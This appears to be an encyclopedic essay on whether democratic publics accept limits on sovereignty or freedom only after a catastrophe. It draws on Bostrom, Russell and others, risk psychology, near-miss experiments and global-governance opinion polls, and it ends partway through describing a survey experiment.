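# Do democratic publics accept limits on freedom only after catastrophe? The politics of reforming governance for existential risk

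## The claim and what it asserts

Many writers on existential risk believe that voters in democracies will give up national sovereignty or personal freedom for collective safety only after a catastrophe, or a narrow escape from one, has frightened them. This prediction about how publics behave differs from the moral view that people ought to accept such limits and from the view that humanity cannot survive without them, though the same writers often hold several of these views. Someone could think world government unnecessary or dreadful and still believe that only a disaster would bring it about.

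An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very large worldwide harm that humanity could survive. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines "civilizational devastation" as any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half lasting over a decade. By his reckoning, that death toll is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the 1918 influenza, as a share of the people alive at the time.

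A near-miss is an event that could have become a catastrophe and did not, such as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. A warning shot is a harmful or alarming event, smaller than the feared catastrophe, that people could read as evidence of it. The American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo, in 1954, fits the description. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15, and the fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Anyone who feared that weapons scientists might one day miscalculate on a far larger scale now had something to point to. (Whether a warning shot in fact warns anybody is a separate matter.)

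Sovereignty is a state's right to make final decisions within its own territory. A supranational body makes decisions that bind its member states. The European Union does this in many fields, whereas most United Nations General Assembly resolutions are only recommendations.

### Proposals to limit freedom or sovereignty

The modern argument took shape after the first atomic bombs. Sundaram (2023), in *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, recounts how Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and others came to favour world government as a way to prevent wars that might now prove fatal to humanity. Russell asked whether a "scientific" society could be stable, and by that he meant, according to *Can a Scientific Society Be Stable?*, a newspaper summary of his lecture on the subject, one whose daily life, economy and politics depend on scientific knowledge and technique. Russell (1952), in *The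 Impact of Science on Society*, answered that it could, on four conditions:

1. a single world government with a monopoly of armed force, and so able to enforce peace;
2. prosperity general enough that no region has cause to envy another;
3. a low birth rate everywhere, so that world population stays roughly constant;
4. room for individual initiative in work and play, with power spread as widely as the necessary political and economic framework allows.

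The first condition would take armies away from states, and the third would affect decisions made within households. The fourth favours freedom, and Russell plainly did not think of himself as its enemy. His list sets out what stability requires but not how nations would come to agree to it. In 1945 he had argued for forcing a world government into being, which does not suggest much faith in persuasion. He expected vast upheavals and terrible suffering on the way to stability, because the world was so far from meeting the conditions. Sundaram instead presents these as the penalty if the conditions are not met. Russell's view is close to the claim, though he does not say that suffering would change anyone's mind. In *Human Society in Ethics and Politics*, Russell (1954) quoted the same conclusion and still called it very doubtful whether such a society could last.

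In the 1970s the worry spread from bombs to population, pollution and scarce resources, and the proposed limits now fell on consumers rather than armies. The American economist Robert Heilbroner, in *An Inquiry into the Human Prospect* (1974), doubted that democratic governments could restrain growth in time and thought authoritarian ones might manage it better, a forecast he regretted. Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher, argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) that humanity's new power over nature called for a new ethics. He also weighed the advantage an autocracy would have in imposing sacrifices that voters would not choose. Both men saw the public's likely refusal as a reason to take undemocratic government seriously.

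Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu drew a different conclusion from the same pessimism. In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), they argue that human morality evolved for small groups and immediate harms, so it copes badly with climate change and weapons of mass destruction. According to Law & Liberty's *Turn On, Tune In, Recycle*, a critical review of the book, they want people in rich democracies to consume less and give up some privacy so that governments can stop terrorists with such weapons, but think voters as they are will accept neither. Cook's *Are drugs or democracy our bulwark against the apocalypse?* quotes their view that democracy now seems more likely to end history by failing on climate change than by triumphing. They would keep democracy but change the voters through "moral bioenhancement", the use of drugs or genetic engineering, alongside ordinary moral education, to strengthen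 altruism and the sense of justice. Their *Moral Enhancement* calls this essential, but they admit in a passage of the book quoted in Andersson's *Moral Enhancement Won't Work For The Very Reason It Is Claimed To Be Desirable* that nobody has found a precise enough method and perhaps nobody will.

This proposal is weakest on consent. Persson and Savulescu have argued that enhancement should be compulsory, since a voluntary scheme would fail if enough people declined. But in a democracy the unenhanced would have to vote for it. As Law & Liberty points out, people who refuse a lower standard of living would have to agree to take a chemical that makes them accept one. Andersson adds that whoever designs the programme would share the defects it is meant to cure. *Book review: Unfit for the Future* objects that the book dismisses any moral right to privacy in four pages and ignores the harmless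 people whom exposure would hurt. All of this rests on the assumption that publics will not make large sacrifices, which the COVID-19 lockdowns tested. Persson and Savulescu want to improve people's motives before a disaster happens, so their remedy does not rely on one.

Bostrom's argument is the most developed of the group, and readers often misstate it. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been harmless so far, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesises that, if technological development continues, humanity will at some point reach capabilities that make devastation extremely likely unless it leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, no authority can reliably make states cooperate when vital security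 interests are at stake, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them.

Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question and says only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. If it is true, a general ability to protect civilisation would require much stronger preventive policing and global governance. The possibility that it is true is therefore a reason to build both, roughly in proportion to its probability. He expressly declines to say whether that reason outweighs the danger of despotism. Sundaram, who thinks Bostrom relies too much on control from above, reads him the same way.

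The limits he describes are severe. In his "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones, software screens the feed, and officers intervene when they see something suspicious. He calculates that covering the whole world would cost about $140 per person per year, or under 1 per cent of world output. States would answer to an institution able to prevent them from using the worst weapons or racing to build them.

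He does say that catastrophe could create the will for such measures, though he hedges. In his "easy nukes" thought experiment, anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Political support for confiscating such materials would ordinarily be very hard to find, but governments could probably muster it "after mushroom clouds had risen over a few cities". He later writes that several spectacular warning shots would plausibly make the danger clear to everyone, and that after the ruin of a few great cities the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Without such evidence, the will to act "may never materialize".

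That is a good part of the claim, though Bostrom states it as conjecture and without data. He also describes routes that bypass it. Surveillance might spread gradually, without any shock, because people find it convenient. One superpower might also become dominant enough to impose protection on everyone else, which would satisfy the hypothesis without needing the consent of the people it governed. He suggests that a surveillance project begun in calm could carry less risk of totalitarianism than one rushed through in a crisis.

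The philosopher Michael Huemer reached a similar conclusion from libertarian premises in *The Case for Tyranny* (2020), a blog post whose title he admits he chose to attract clicks. He reasons that technology keeps getting more powerful, cheaper and easier to misuse, until a single person can destroy everything, and that somebody among eight billion people will want to. He considers controls on particular dangerous technologies, which fail if nobody foresees the danger, and defensive technologies, which he thinks lose because destroying is easier than protecting. That leaves closely monitoring everyone at all times, especially government officials. He then asks his readers to suggest a better alternative. He does not want camps or a ban on criticising the government, and he does not discuss whether the public would agree to the monitoring.

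Some writers dispute the premise that free societies need such rescue. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, argue that this literature underrates the institutions that have kept liberal societies going despite earlier predictions of crisis. *Democratising Risk*, a chapter on the field's methods, warns that the field's recommendations could do net harm. Arguing for limits does not always mean arguing against liberalism. Schmidt, in *The Freedom of Future People*, holds that concern for freedom can justify some restrictions on people alive now, for instance to slow climate change, because they protect the freedom of people who come later.

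### The five parts of the claim

The prediction that publics will accept limits only after a fright bundles together several statements, and each needs its own evidence.

1. Before a disaster, publics refuse. Crooked Timber's *Is there a democratic path to civilizational survival?* (2022) gives a typical version: a democratic majority in North America or Western Europe for cutting living standards to about the Latin American average would be surprising, even if the cut were necessary. This is a judgement of plausibility about one very large sacrifice, and says little about smaller ones.
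2. A disaster changes their minds. Bostrom's mushroom clouds belong here.
3. A near-miss can do the same. His "warning shots" offer less support for this than the phrase suggests, because his main example is the destruction of whole cities. He also observes that decades of acknowledged nuclear danger during the Cold War produced only limited disarmament.
4. Acceptance lasts long enough to build institutions. Bostrom is doubtful. Governments need time to negotiate and set up an international arrangement, and by the time one reluctant nation is ready to join, another may have changed its mind.
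5. The institutions address the next risk and not only the last one. Surveillance that catches a lone terrorist does little about two states racing to strike first, and Bostrom thinks it could even make their rivalry worse.

The view that reform is hopeless before a disaster depends only on the first part of the claim, but the view that the world can wait, because a scare will bring reform in time, requires all four of the other parts to be true. Suppose, for illustration, that the second part has a 70 per cent chance of being true and that each later part has the same chance given the ones before it. The chance that all four are true is then about 24 per cent.

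### Whom the limits bind

"Giving up freedom" can mean that a state loses the right to keep certain weapons, a firm or laboratory needs a licence, or an ordinary citizen has to wear a camera. These limits burden different groups in different ways, and a voter may welcome one while refusing another.

Laboratory research can be restricted with hardly any public involvement. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some of them called for a voluntary pause on certain experiments. Sundaram reports that researchers, as far as anyone can tell, kept to the pause, and that in 1975 about 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar in California, with a handful of lawyers and one bioethicist, and agreed on safety guidelines that later shaped regulation in the United States and elsewhere. These restrictions came before anyone had been harmed, but they were accepted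 mostly by the researchers they applied to, so Asilomar is weak evidence about what voters would accept.

Most of the modest steps Bostrom recommends would control access to biotechnology: background checks for staff in some biological laboratories, stricter checks on customers who buy supplies, and DNA synthesis by a few closely monitored providers instead of on machines that anyone can own. These steps work while the dangerous ingredients are scarce. In the "easy nukes" scenario, any kitchen could be a weapons laboratory, so limits on laboratories would have to apply to everybody. Limits would also have to apply to states when their own incentives are the danger, or when one country's refusal to police its citizens endangers all the others. A poll showing support for licensing laboratories would be weak evidence that the same people would accept inspectors with authority over their government,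 and weaker still that they would accept the neck camera.

### Learning from something smaller

A city can raise its levees after a flood, but an existential catastrophe would leave either nobody to learn from it or no way to recover what humanity had lost. Sundaram similarly points out that no insurer could pay out after human extinction. Any event that frightens a public into reform must therefore be smaller, such as a survivable catastrophe, a warning shot or a near-miss, and people must then connect it with a larger danger they have never seen.

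It is unclear how often a smaller event will precede a catastrophe. Huemer expects humanity to ignore each risk until it looks imminent, when it may be too late to stop. A commenter signing as Brian objected that technologies do not go from harmless to world-ending overnight, and that an attack on something like the internet or the financial markets would probably provide a warning. That seems reasonable for weapons that improve gradually, but it fails for a danger that appears all at once. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller wondered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and his colleagues calculated that it would not. If they had been wrong, the first sign of the mistake would have been the first atomic test, in July 1945, which nobody would have survived.

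## Why a disaster might move publics, and why it might not

The claim depends on how people react to near misses and to disasters they survive. Psychologists have studied why individuals overlook dangers they have never experienced, and political scientists have studied what governments do once a danger has everyone's attention. Few of them had human extinction in mind, so applying their results to it means extrapolating a long way from hurricanes, flood insurance and oil spills.

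### Why people neglect risks they have not seen

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed in 1973 that people often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut they called the availability heuristic. It usually works, because common things tend to be easy to remember, but it misleads when some dangers get more attention than others. Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues (1978) asked Americans to estimate annual deaths from various causes. Respondents thought accidents killed roughly as many people as disease, which actually killed about sixteen times as many.

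People who judge a risk by how easily they can remember examples should underestimate the risk of human extinction, because no one can remember one. But Tversky and Kahneman thought people could also judge a risk by how easily they can imagine it, and films have helped most people imagine the end of the world. It is hard to say whether an asteroid film makes people think a real impact is more likely or makes them think of it as entertainment.

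A real disaster gives people the example they lacked, but its effect fades. Carrier Management (2024), an insurance trade publication, reported on five surveys of 2,774 Texas and Florida residents, whose sense of their hurricane risk declined over time. Gabrielle Wong-Parodi, one of the researchers, observed that residents tended to take easy steps, such as getting an emergency supply kit, and to skip costlier ones, such as buying flood insurance.

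Fear also distorts judgement through what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls probability neglect. When an outcome stirs strong emotion, people tend to react to how bad it would be and hardly at all to how likely it is. His evidence includes an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee (2001), who asked people what they would pay to avoid a risk of electric shock. The typical answer was $7 for a 1 per cent risk and only $10 for a 99 per cent risk. When the threatened loss was $20 in cash, the answers were $1 and $18, much closer to what the odds would justify.

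A public that reacts this way could go suddenly from near-indifference to alarm, even though the real risk had barely changed. That supports the idea that disasters change minds, but it also suggests that frightened voters would be poor judges of whether a measure is proportionate. This reaction doesn't explain the earlier indifference, which also requires a habit of rounding small chances down to zero. Gary McClelland and colleagues (1993) observed this habit in laboratory insurance auctions, where some people facing an unlikely loss bid nothing and others bid far more than the cover was worth.

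Many people do better than this when they are told the odds. Kunreuther and Pauly (2015), in *Insurance Decision-Making For Rare Events*, told participants in a web experiment how likely a hurricane was and what it would cost them, then let them buy insurance over several periods. Of the participants, 63 per cent behaved consistently with expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, in which people weigh each outcome by its probability. But there is no agreed probability of an existential catastrophe to give voters.

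People's feelings also don't grow in proportion to the number of lives at stake. David Fetherstonhaugh, Paul Slovic and colleagues (1997) asked people to value aid that would save 4,500 lives in a refugee camp. People valued it more when the camp held 11,000 refugees than when it held 250,000. Someone can understand that extinction would be worse than a flood and still feel less about it, so an appeal based on eight billion deaths may gain little from the size of the figure.

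The American legal scholar Jonathan Wiener combined several of these causes. *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, a lecture summary from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), begins with the tragedy of the commons, in which people deplete a shared resource because each gains by taking more. Societies can overcome such tragedies because they see the damage and learn to act together, but they get no such practice with rare catastrophes. *The tragedy of the uncommons* (Wiener 2016) attributes the neglect of rare catastrophes to unavailability, "mass numbing" and a political cause it calls "underdeterrence". The prospect of a lawsuit or a lost election restrains people, but a large enough catastrophe would leave no court or electorate to hold them to account.

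Wiener therefore expects experts to worry more than the public about very rare dangers, whereas the public often worries more about dangers that people have experienced. He argues that the impossibility of learning from experience is a better reason to act early than uncertainty is. He also warns that precaution against one catastrophe can raise the risk of another. Bostrom faces this problem when he weighs the benefits of surveillance against the danger of despotism.

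Governments do sometimes act on dangers that nobody living has experienced. In 1998 NASA committed to finding 90 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometre. Astronomers had watched pieces of a comet strike Jupiter four years earlier, which no doubt helped build support, but no one on Earth had been harmed. Because the search was cheap and restricted nobody's freedom, it is evidence against the idea that people ignore every unseen risk, but much weaker evidence about whether they would make large sacrifices to reduce one.

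### Giddens's paradox

In *The Politics of Climate Change*, the sociologist Anthony Giddens (2011) describes a tighter version of the problem, which he calls "Giddens's paradox". He argues that many people will do nothing concrete about the dangers of global warming because these are not tangible or visible in daily life, but that if they wait for catastrophes that are "irrefutably the result of climate change", they will act too late. He treats people's preference for small rewards now over larger ones later as a special case of this paradox. For example, a teenager who knows that smoking kills may still take it up because she can hardly imagine being 40.

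Whether waiting really is too late depends on the danger. *Extended review*, a hostile notice of the book, quotes an earlier wording in which waiting would "by definition" be too late. The second edition drops the phrase and gives a physical reason: greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for centuries, and no one knows how to get them out again. That is the better argument. Where people can reverse the damage, or where a small accident comes well before the large one, waiting for something visible might cost lives without costing everything. (The reviewer also thought the idea too simple and well known to name after oneself, which is fair, though it has no bearing on whether the idea is true.)

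The paradox also assumes that people fail to act because they cannot see the danger. Johnston and Deeming, in *A reflection on “Giddens’s paradox”*, describe it differently, as public concern falling while climate scientists become more certain. One reason they take from Giddens is that companies that would lose money from cutting emissions run well-funded campaigns, often using disinformation. If so, these campaigns cause some of the public's refusal before a disaster, and opposing campaigns might undo it. Seeing a flood would not settle the matter either, since the same companies could dispute its cause.

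### From event to policy

In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon explained why public alarm does not always lead to new laws, building on an earlier theory that problems, solutions and decision-makers often exist independently and combine unpredictably. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes his three "streams". In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as something government should deal with, perhaps because of a major event. In the policy stream, specialists develop and argue over proposals, often for years before anyone else takes an interest. The politics stream includes elections, interest groups and the national mood. A policy window opens when the three streams come together, and it closes when attention moves on or the people in office change.

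A disaster can create the problem and some of the public mood that lead to reform, but people still have to develop a proposal. Advocates of an international body to control dangerous research would need a workable plan before the crisis, or governments would probably adopt whatever plan someone else had ready. In Kingdon's theory, policy windows can also open without a disaster, after an election or when a statistic worsens. Maricopa Community Colleges' *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity* gives the example of American doctors reporting a rise in deaths from opioid addiction in the early 2000s, which drew policymakers' attention to the problem. Governments ignore many other statistics because they cannot address every problem at once.

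Thomas Birkland, another American political scientist, turned Kingdon's loose idea of a focusing event into something researchers could study. He defined focusing events as sudden, relatively rare events that cause harm or reveal the possibility of greater harm to come. The harm falls on a particular place or community. The public and policymakers learn of the event at almost the same time, so officials have little chance to settle on an interpretation before the public hears the news.

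Such events more reliably change what governments discuss than what they enact. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, Birkland (1998) examined natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most changed the dominant issues in their field. They could also mobilise interest groups, some of which tried to widen the issue while others tried to contain it. Much depended on who was already organised. In the United States, seismologists and engineers could use each earthquake to argue for measures they already favoured, while hurricane policy had weaker advocates. The *Exxon Valdez* tanker spill of 1989 helped break a years-long deadlock in Congress over bills on who should pay for oil spills, and the Oil Pollution Act followed in 1990.

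Existential risk does not fit this pattern well. Everybody is a potential victim, so no town or industry has a special reason to organise, and a near-miss leaves no bereaved families to press for an inquiry. Somebody else has to explain what the event meant. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing*, which takes COVID-19 as its case, emphasises how policy entrepreneurs, people who promote a favoured solution, use narratives about an event to argue for change. Different entrepreneurs can use the same event to argue for opposite changes.

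Sputnik is the cautionary example. The Soviet Union launched the first artificial satellite on 4 October 1957. It hurt nobody, but Americans saw it as a sign that Soviet rockets might soon carry nuclear warheads to their cities. Proposals for bigger missile, space and science programmes already had supporters, and Lyndon Johnson, then the Senate majority leader, opened hearings in November. Within a year the Pentagon had a new agency for advanced research, Congress had created NASA, and the federal government was funding the teaching of science, mathematics and foreign languages. In 1960 John F. Kennedy campaigned on the claim that the United States was behind in a "missile gap", but it turned out to be ahead.

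The shock therefore made new policies possible, and most of those that followed were competitive. President Eisenhower proposed in January 1958 that the two countries keep outer space for peaceful purposes, but a treaty banning nuclear weapons from orbit came only in 1967. Americans had learned that a rival was ahead, and catching up was an obvious response. They might have reacted differently to an accident that threatened both countries and that neither could blame on the other. A warning shot can make people want restraint, but if they think the danger is falling behind a rival, it can just as easily make them want to compete harder.

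### How people read a near-miss

Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) found, in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, that a near-miss can make people less likely to protect themselves. They ran two studies with members of the public and specialists in risk analysis and natural disasters. Participants chose how much flood insurance to buy in the first study and decided whether to evacuate before a possible hurricane in the second. The researchers compared people who had experienced a near-miss with people who had not.

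According to *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*, a Newswise press release on the research, people who had experienced a near miss were less willing to evacuate and chose less insurance, and some chose none. Both the public and the specialists showed this pattern, so ignorance of risk probably doesn't fully explain it. Dillon suggested that people may acknowledge that luck played a part and still come to treat the good outcome as "more of a sure thing".

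How people react to a near-miss depends on how they interpret it. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, distinguishes a "resilient" near-miss, from which people conclude that the system held, from a "vulnerable" one, from which they conclude that it nearly failed. If a hurricane turns away from a city at the last moment, a resident may conclude that hurricanes don't hit her city or that one almost did. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, tested the distinction with a household facing a hurricane, a cruise in hurricane season and an offshore oil rig. People who saw the near-miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated later danger and took more risks. Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened counteracted this and encouraged precaution.

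In a later experiment, Dillon and Tinsley (2015, *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*) told some participants facing a hurricane threat about an earlier near-miss with no bad consequences, others about a near-miss with conspicuous signs of harm, and the rest about no near-miss. Those told of the harmless near-miss were less likely to take protective measures than either of the other groups. They had become more optimistic, though their general appetite for risk had not changed. The comparison is good evidence that visible harm removes false comfort, but weaker evidence that an alarming near-miss makes people more careful than they would have been without one.

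Sandman, a risk-communication consultant, calls this research "unequivocal" in showing that people are much more likely to find near-misses reassuring than alarming. Other evidence is more mixed. Dillon herself describes a study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of two hurricanes in 1996. Bertha missed South Carolina after people there had evacuated, but that needless evacuation played only a minor part in their decisions when Fran approached. *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter*, a review and survey of farm safety in Ireland, cites some studies in which farmers became more cautious after a close call and others in which they became less cautious, with some evidence that any extra caution wears off. Research outside the laboratory also supports the reassuring effect. *Freezing-Rain Experience and Household Preparedness* describes research finding that Californians who came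 through the Loma Prieta earthquake without serious damage tended to assume that its aftershocks would not harm them either.

Most of the experiments asked individuals what they would do in an imagined situation, usually to protect themselves. Voting to limit everyone's freedom is a different decision. Voters who feel safe may still defer to experts, and frightened voters may reject the proposed remedy. Dillon also leaves open what happens when people who interpret the same event differently have to decide together, as they do in a democracy. The hope that an AI incident will serve as a warning shot depends on the alarming interpretation prevailing.

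### What a near-miss should teach

People are sometimes right to find a near-miss reassuring. How much a near-miss should raise someone's estimate of a risk depends on what she already believes about how near-misses and catastrophes are related. The numbers in the two examples below are invented.

Suppose Anna thinks the annual risk of some catastrophe is either 0.1 per cent or 2 per cent, and puts the odds at 9 to 1 in favour of the lower figure. She is also sure that near-misses are ten times as common as catastrophes. The chance of a near-miss in any year is then 1 per cent if the lower figure is right and 20 per cent if the higher one is. Her expected annual risk of catastrophe is

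(0.9 × 0.1%) + (0.1 × 2%) = 0.29%.

Then a near-miss happens. It was twenty times as likely under the higher figure, so her odds move from 9 to 1 in favour of the lower figure to 20 to 9 in favour of the higher one. The probability of the higher figure rises from 10 per cent to 20/29, or about 69 per cent, and the expected annual risk becomes

(0.31 × 0.1%) + (0.69 × 2%) ≈ 1.4%.

A single event that harmed no one raises the estimate to nearly five times its previous level. It would take more than a decade without another such event to bring the estimate back down.

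Ben, who sees the same event, thinks he knows how often dangerous incidents occur but not how often the safeguards fail to stop them. He considers it equally likely that the safeguards are bad and fail in half of all incidents, or that they are good and fail in one in 200. He therefore gives the next incident about a 25 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. When it ends harmlessly, he reasons that good safeguards would have produced that result 99.5 per cent of the time and bad ones only half the time. His confidence that the safeguards are good rises from 50 to about 67 per cent, and his estimate of the chance that the following incident will end in catastrophe falls to about 17 per cent. After five harmless incidents in a row, that estimate is about 2 per cent.

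Anna and Ben both did the arithmetic correctly, but they started from different assumptions. Anna fixed the ratio of near-misses to catastrophes in advance, so another near-miss could only raise her estimate of the danger. Ben left that ratio open and could only take another harmless ending as evidence of better protection. Most people would be unsure both how often incidents happen and how well the safeguards work, so a near-miss could honestly leave them more worried or less.

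Even for workplaces, where accidents are common enough to count, sources give different ratios of near-misses to accidents. The American safety writer Herbert Heinrich proposed a ratio around 1930, usually given as 300 harmless incidents and 29 minor injuries for each major injury. *Relationship Between Companies' Responses to Near-Miss Reports and Turnover Intentions of Workers* attributes to him 300 near-misses for each *minor* accident, which would make 8,700 for each major one. There is no comparable record for global catastrophes.

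Whether Anna or Ben is right should depend on how the disaster was avoided. Ben has a point if a safeguard worked as its designers intended, but not if the wind happened to change. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979 gave some support to both, because the reactor core was badly damaged but the containment building held. Ben's method has a further weakness when the feared outcome is extinction, since nobody would be alive to record a failure. Survivors will always see a record free of extinction, however bad the safeguards are. Philosophers disagree about how much to correct for this.

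### Predictions for the five parts of the claim

The theories differ on the five parts of the claim, and several cover only some of the parts. Some entries below extend a theory to a question its author did not address.

| Part of the claim | Availability and Wiener | Giddens's paradox | Kingdon and Birkland | Near-miss experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Publics refuse limits before a disaster | Likely, mostly from indifference | Likely where the change is costly | Not always; an election or a worsening statistic can open a window | No prediction |
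| 2. A disaster changes their minds | Yes, and sharply | Yes, perhaps too late | It changes the agenda; law needs ready proposals and political support | Visible harm should raise caution |
| 3. A near-miss does the same | Only if it is vivid | Unlikely while people can dispute the danger | Possible, but few victims will organise | Often the reverse, unless people see how close it was |
| 4. Acceptance lasts | No, because memories fade | Only if governments build it into institutions and daily life | The window closes, though laws may remain | No prediction |
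| 5. Institutions address the next risk | Unlikely; people prepare for what they remember | No prediction | Depends on whose proposal was ready | No prediction |

Fading memories are less of a problem for the fourth part than they seem. A law can outlast the fear that produced it, because repealing it takes a majority and a new effort. Powers that governments take in a crisis may also shrink afterwards without returning to their earlier level, which is known as the ratchet effect. This helps treaties less, because every government has to join before support fades among its own public. A treaty that needs annual funding must also keep winning support from voters, who tend to reward disaster relief more than preparation.

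The theories differ over what counts as refusing limits on freedom. If people neglect existential risk because they rarely think about it, many have never refused such limits, and they might agree to restrictions on laboratories or weapons if asked. Giddens, by contrast, describes people who accept that climate change is a major threat but still will not change their lives. Asking these people for a smaller sacrifice might make a large difference, while giving them more information would make little.

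## Surveys on giving up sovereignty before a disaster

Since 2014, pollsters have asked people in about twenty countries whether they would accept a global authority with power over their own governments, and in most of those countries a majority said yes. These polls were taken in calmer years, so they mostly count against the idea that publics refuse limits until a disaster frightens them. But what people would vote for or obey may differ from what they tell a pollster they would accept. The questions were also about sovereignty, so the answers are little guide to whether people would accept surveillance or other limits on private life.

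### The Global Challenges Foundation polls

The Global Challenges Foundation, based in Stockholm, funds work on catastrophic risks and favours stronger global governance. In 2017 it was offering $5 million in prizes for ideas on how to reshape global governance (China Daily, 2017). It hired the British polling firm ComRes to survey 8,101 people online, aged 18 to 64 and from eight countries, between 27 April and 10 May that year.

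The wording appears in ComRes' data tables, *Global Challenges Foundation* (2017). Respondents went through a list of possible catastrophes, including war, pandemics and climate change, before the questions on institutions. The questionnaire then explained that a supranational organisation "does not replace national governments, but places global interests above that of nation-states", and gave the European Union, NATO and the United Nations as examples. Asked whether the world needed a new supranational organisation "to make enforceable global decisions to address global risks", 31 per cent of all respondents answered "yes, definitely" and 40 per cent "yes, maybe". The foundation publicised the combined figure of 71 per cent.

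The three examples bind their members to quite different degrees. A respondent who pictured NATO, which decides by consensus, was agreeing to give up much less sovereignty than one who pictured the EU.

A later question avoided this difficulty by using the word "sovereignty". Respondents chose between two statements, one accepting that their country might "give up some of its sovereignty" to help deal with global risks and the other rejecting this even if it would help. Fifty-nine per cent were willing, 26 per cent were not, and the rest did not know.

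| Country | Wants a new supranational body | Of these, "definitely" | Would give up some sovereignty | Would not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 84% | 46% | 77% | 16% |
| China | 78% | 31% | 47% | 39% |
| South Africa | 76% | 43% | 79% | 12% |
| Brazil | 69% | 31% | 69% | 18% |
| United Kingdom | 69% | 25% | 54% | 28% |
| United States | 67% | 26% | 50% | 34% |
| Australia | 65% | 27% | 49% | 28% |
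| Germany | 62% | 17% | 47% | 35% |
| All eight | 71% | 31% | 59% | 26% |

(The "definitely" column gives percentages of all respondents in the country.)

In all eight countries, more people accepted a loss of sovereignty than refused it. But writers who make the claim usually have rich democracies in mind, and the margin was smaller there. In Australia, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States combined, half of respondents were willing and 31 per cent were not.

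The high Indian figures may not reflect opinion across the country. ComRes weighted its samples by age, gender and region but not by education, and it classed 89 per cent of its Indian respondents as highly educated. The sample included only people who had internet access and answered surveys, which excluded most Indians in 2017.

Some respondents also gave conflicting answers. A body that can enforce its decisions by definition takes some sovereignty from its members, yet 23 per cent of the people who wanted such a body were unwilling for their country to give any up. Only 47 per cent of the whole sample both wanted the body and accepted the loss. That is a large minority, and it is probably a better estimate of considered support than 71 per cent.

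The tables also show that 71 per cent of people who felt the world was growing more dangerous wanted the new body, compared with 82 per cent of those who thought the world had become more secure. China and India supplied nearly half of the more optimistic group and were favourable anyway, but the mix of countries accounts for only about 4 of the 12 points between the groups. Perhaps people who trust institutions both feel safer and want more of them. The comparison cannot show what a real disaster would do, but it does not support the idea that worry alone makes people accept global authority.

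Later polls produced similar results. ComRes questioned 10,030 people between 16 and 27 April 2018, this time including Russia and Sweden, according to the polling company's own summary (Savanta, 2018). *Global Survey Reveals Six in Ten People Think World More Dangerous Place* (Common Dreams, 2018) reported 69 per cent support for a new body. Weapons of mass destruction were the most popular reason for creating one, at 30 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for political violence and 16 per cent for climate change (Democracy Without Borders, *Survey on global governance finds continued support for supranational decision-making*).

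In 2020 another firm, Novus, polled around 1,000 people in each of the same ten countries (Hansson, *Survey shows the general public is ready for discussions about population*). Novus now asked about "binding global decisions" and specified that the organisation would put global interests first only on certain defined issues. Democracy Without Borders' *Survey* (2020) reports average support of 67 per cent, ranging from 89 per cent in India to 51 per cent in Sweden. Democracy Without Borders campaigns for a world parliament, so it had reason to welcome this result. The results came out in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic and show no jump in support.

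The one large change came earlier, when American support rose from 49 per cent in a similar survey in 2014 to 67 per cent in 2017, according to China Daily. No global catastrophe happened in between. Differences in the questions or samples could explain some of the rise, but it is still some evidence, though weak, that public opinion can change without a disaster.

### What people imagine when they hear "world government"

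Some newspapers reported the 2017 poll as showing support for world government. The Week's *Is a world government the answer to global issues?* gave country figures for "support for a world government", although the question said the new body would not replace national governments. *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?* (Ghassim and Pauli, 2024) found that the label matters, in an experiment on more than 42,000 people in 17 countries.

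They ran the experiment in three main rounds. They began in Britain in March 2018, went on to Argentina, China, India, Russia, Spain and the United States in 2019, and finished with ten more countries between May and October 2021, during the pandemic. In each country they divided respondents at random into groups of about equal size, and each group read a different proposal:

- a world government, with no further description;
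- a democratic one, with "free and fair elections" or some other way for people everywhere to take part;
- one with "the right and the power to deal with global issues", such as climate change, poverty and peace, while national governments kept control of everything else;
- one that was both democratic and limited to global issues.

The 2021 survey included two new versions, one of them democratic, that named the coronavirus pandemic in place of the other global issues. Everyone answered on a six-point scale from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support", with no neutral midpoint. The versions were assigned at random, so any difference between the groups beyond sampling error must come from the wording.

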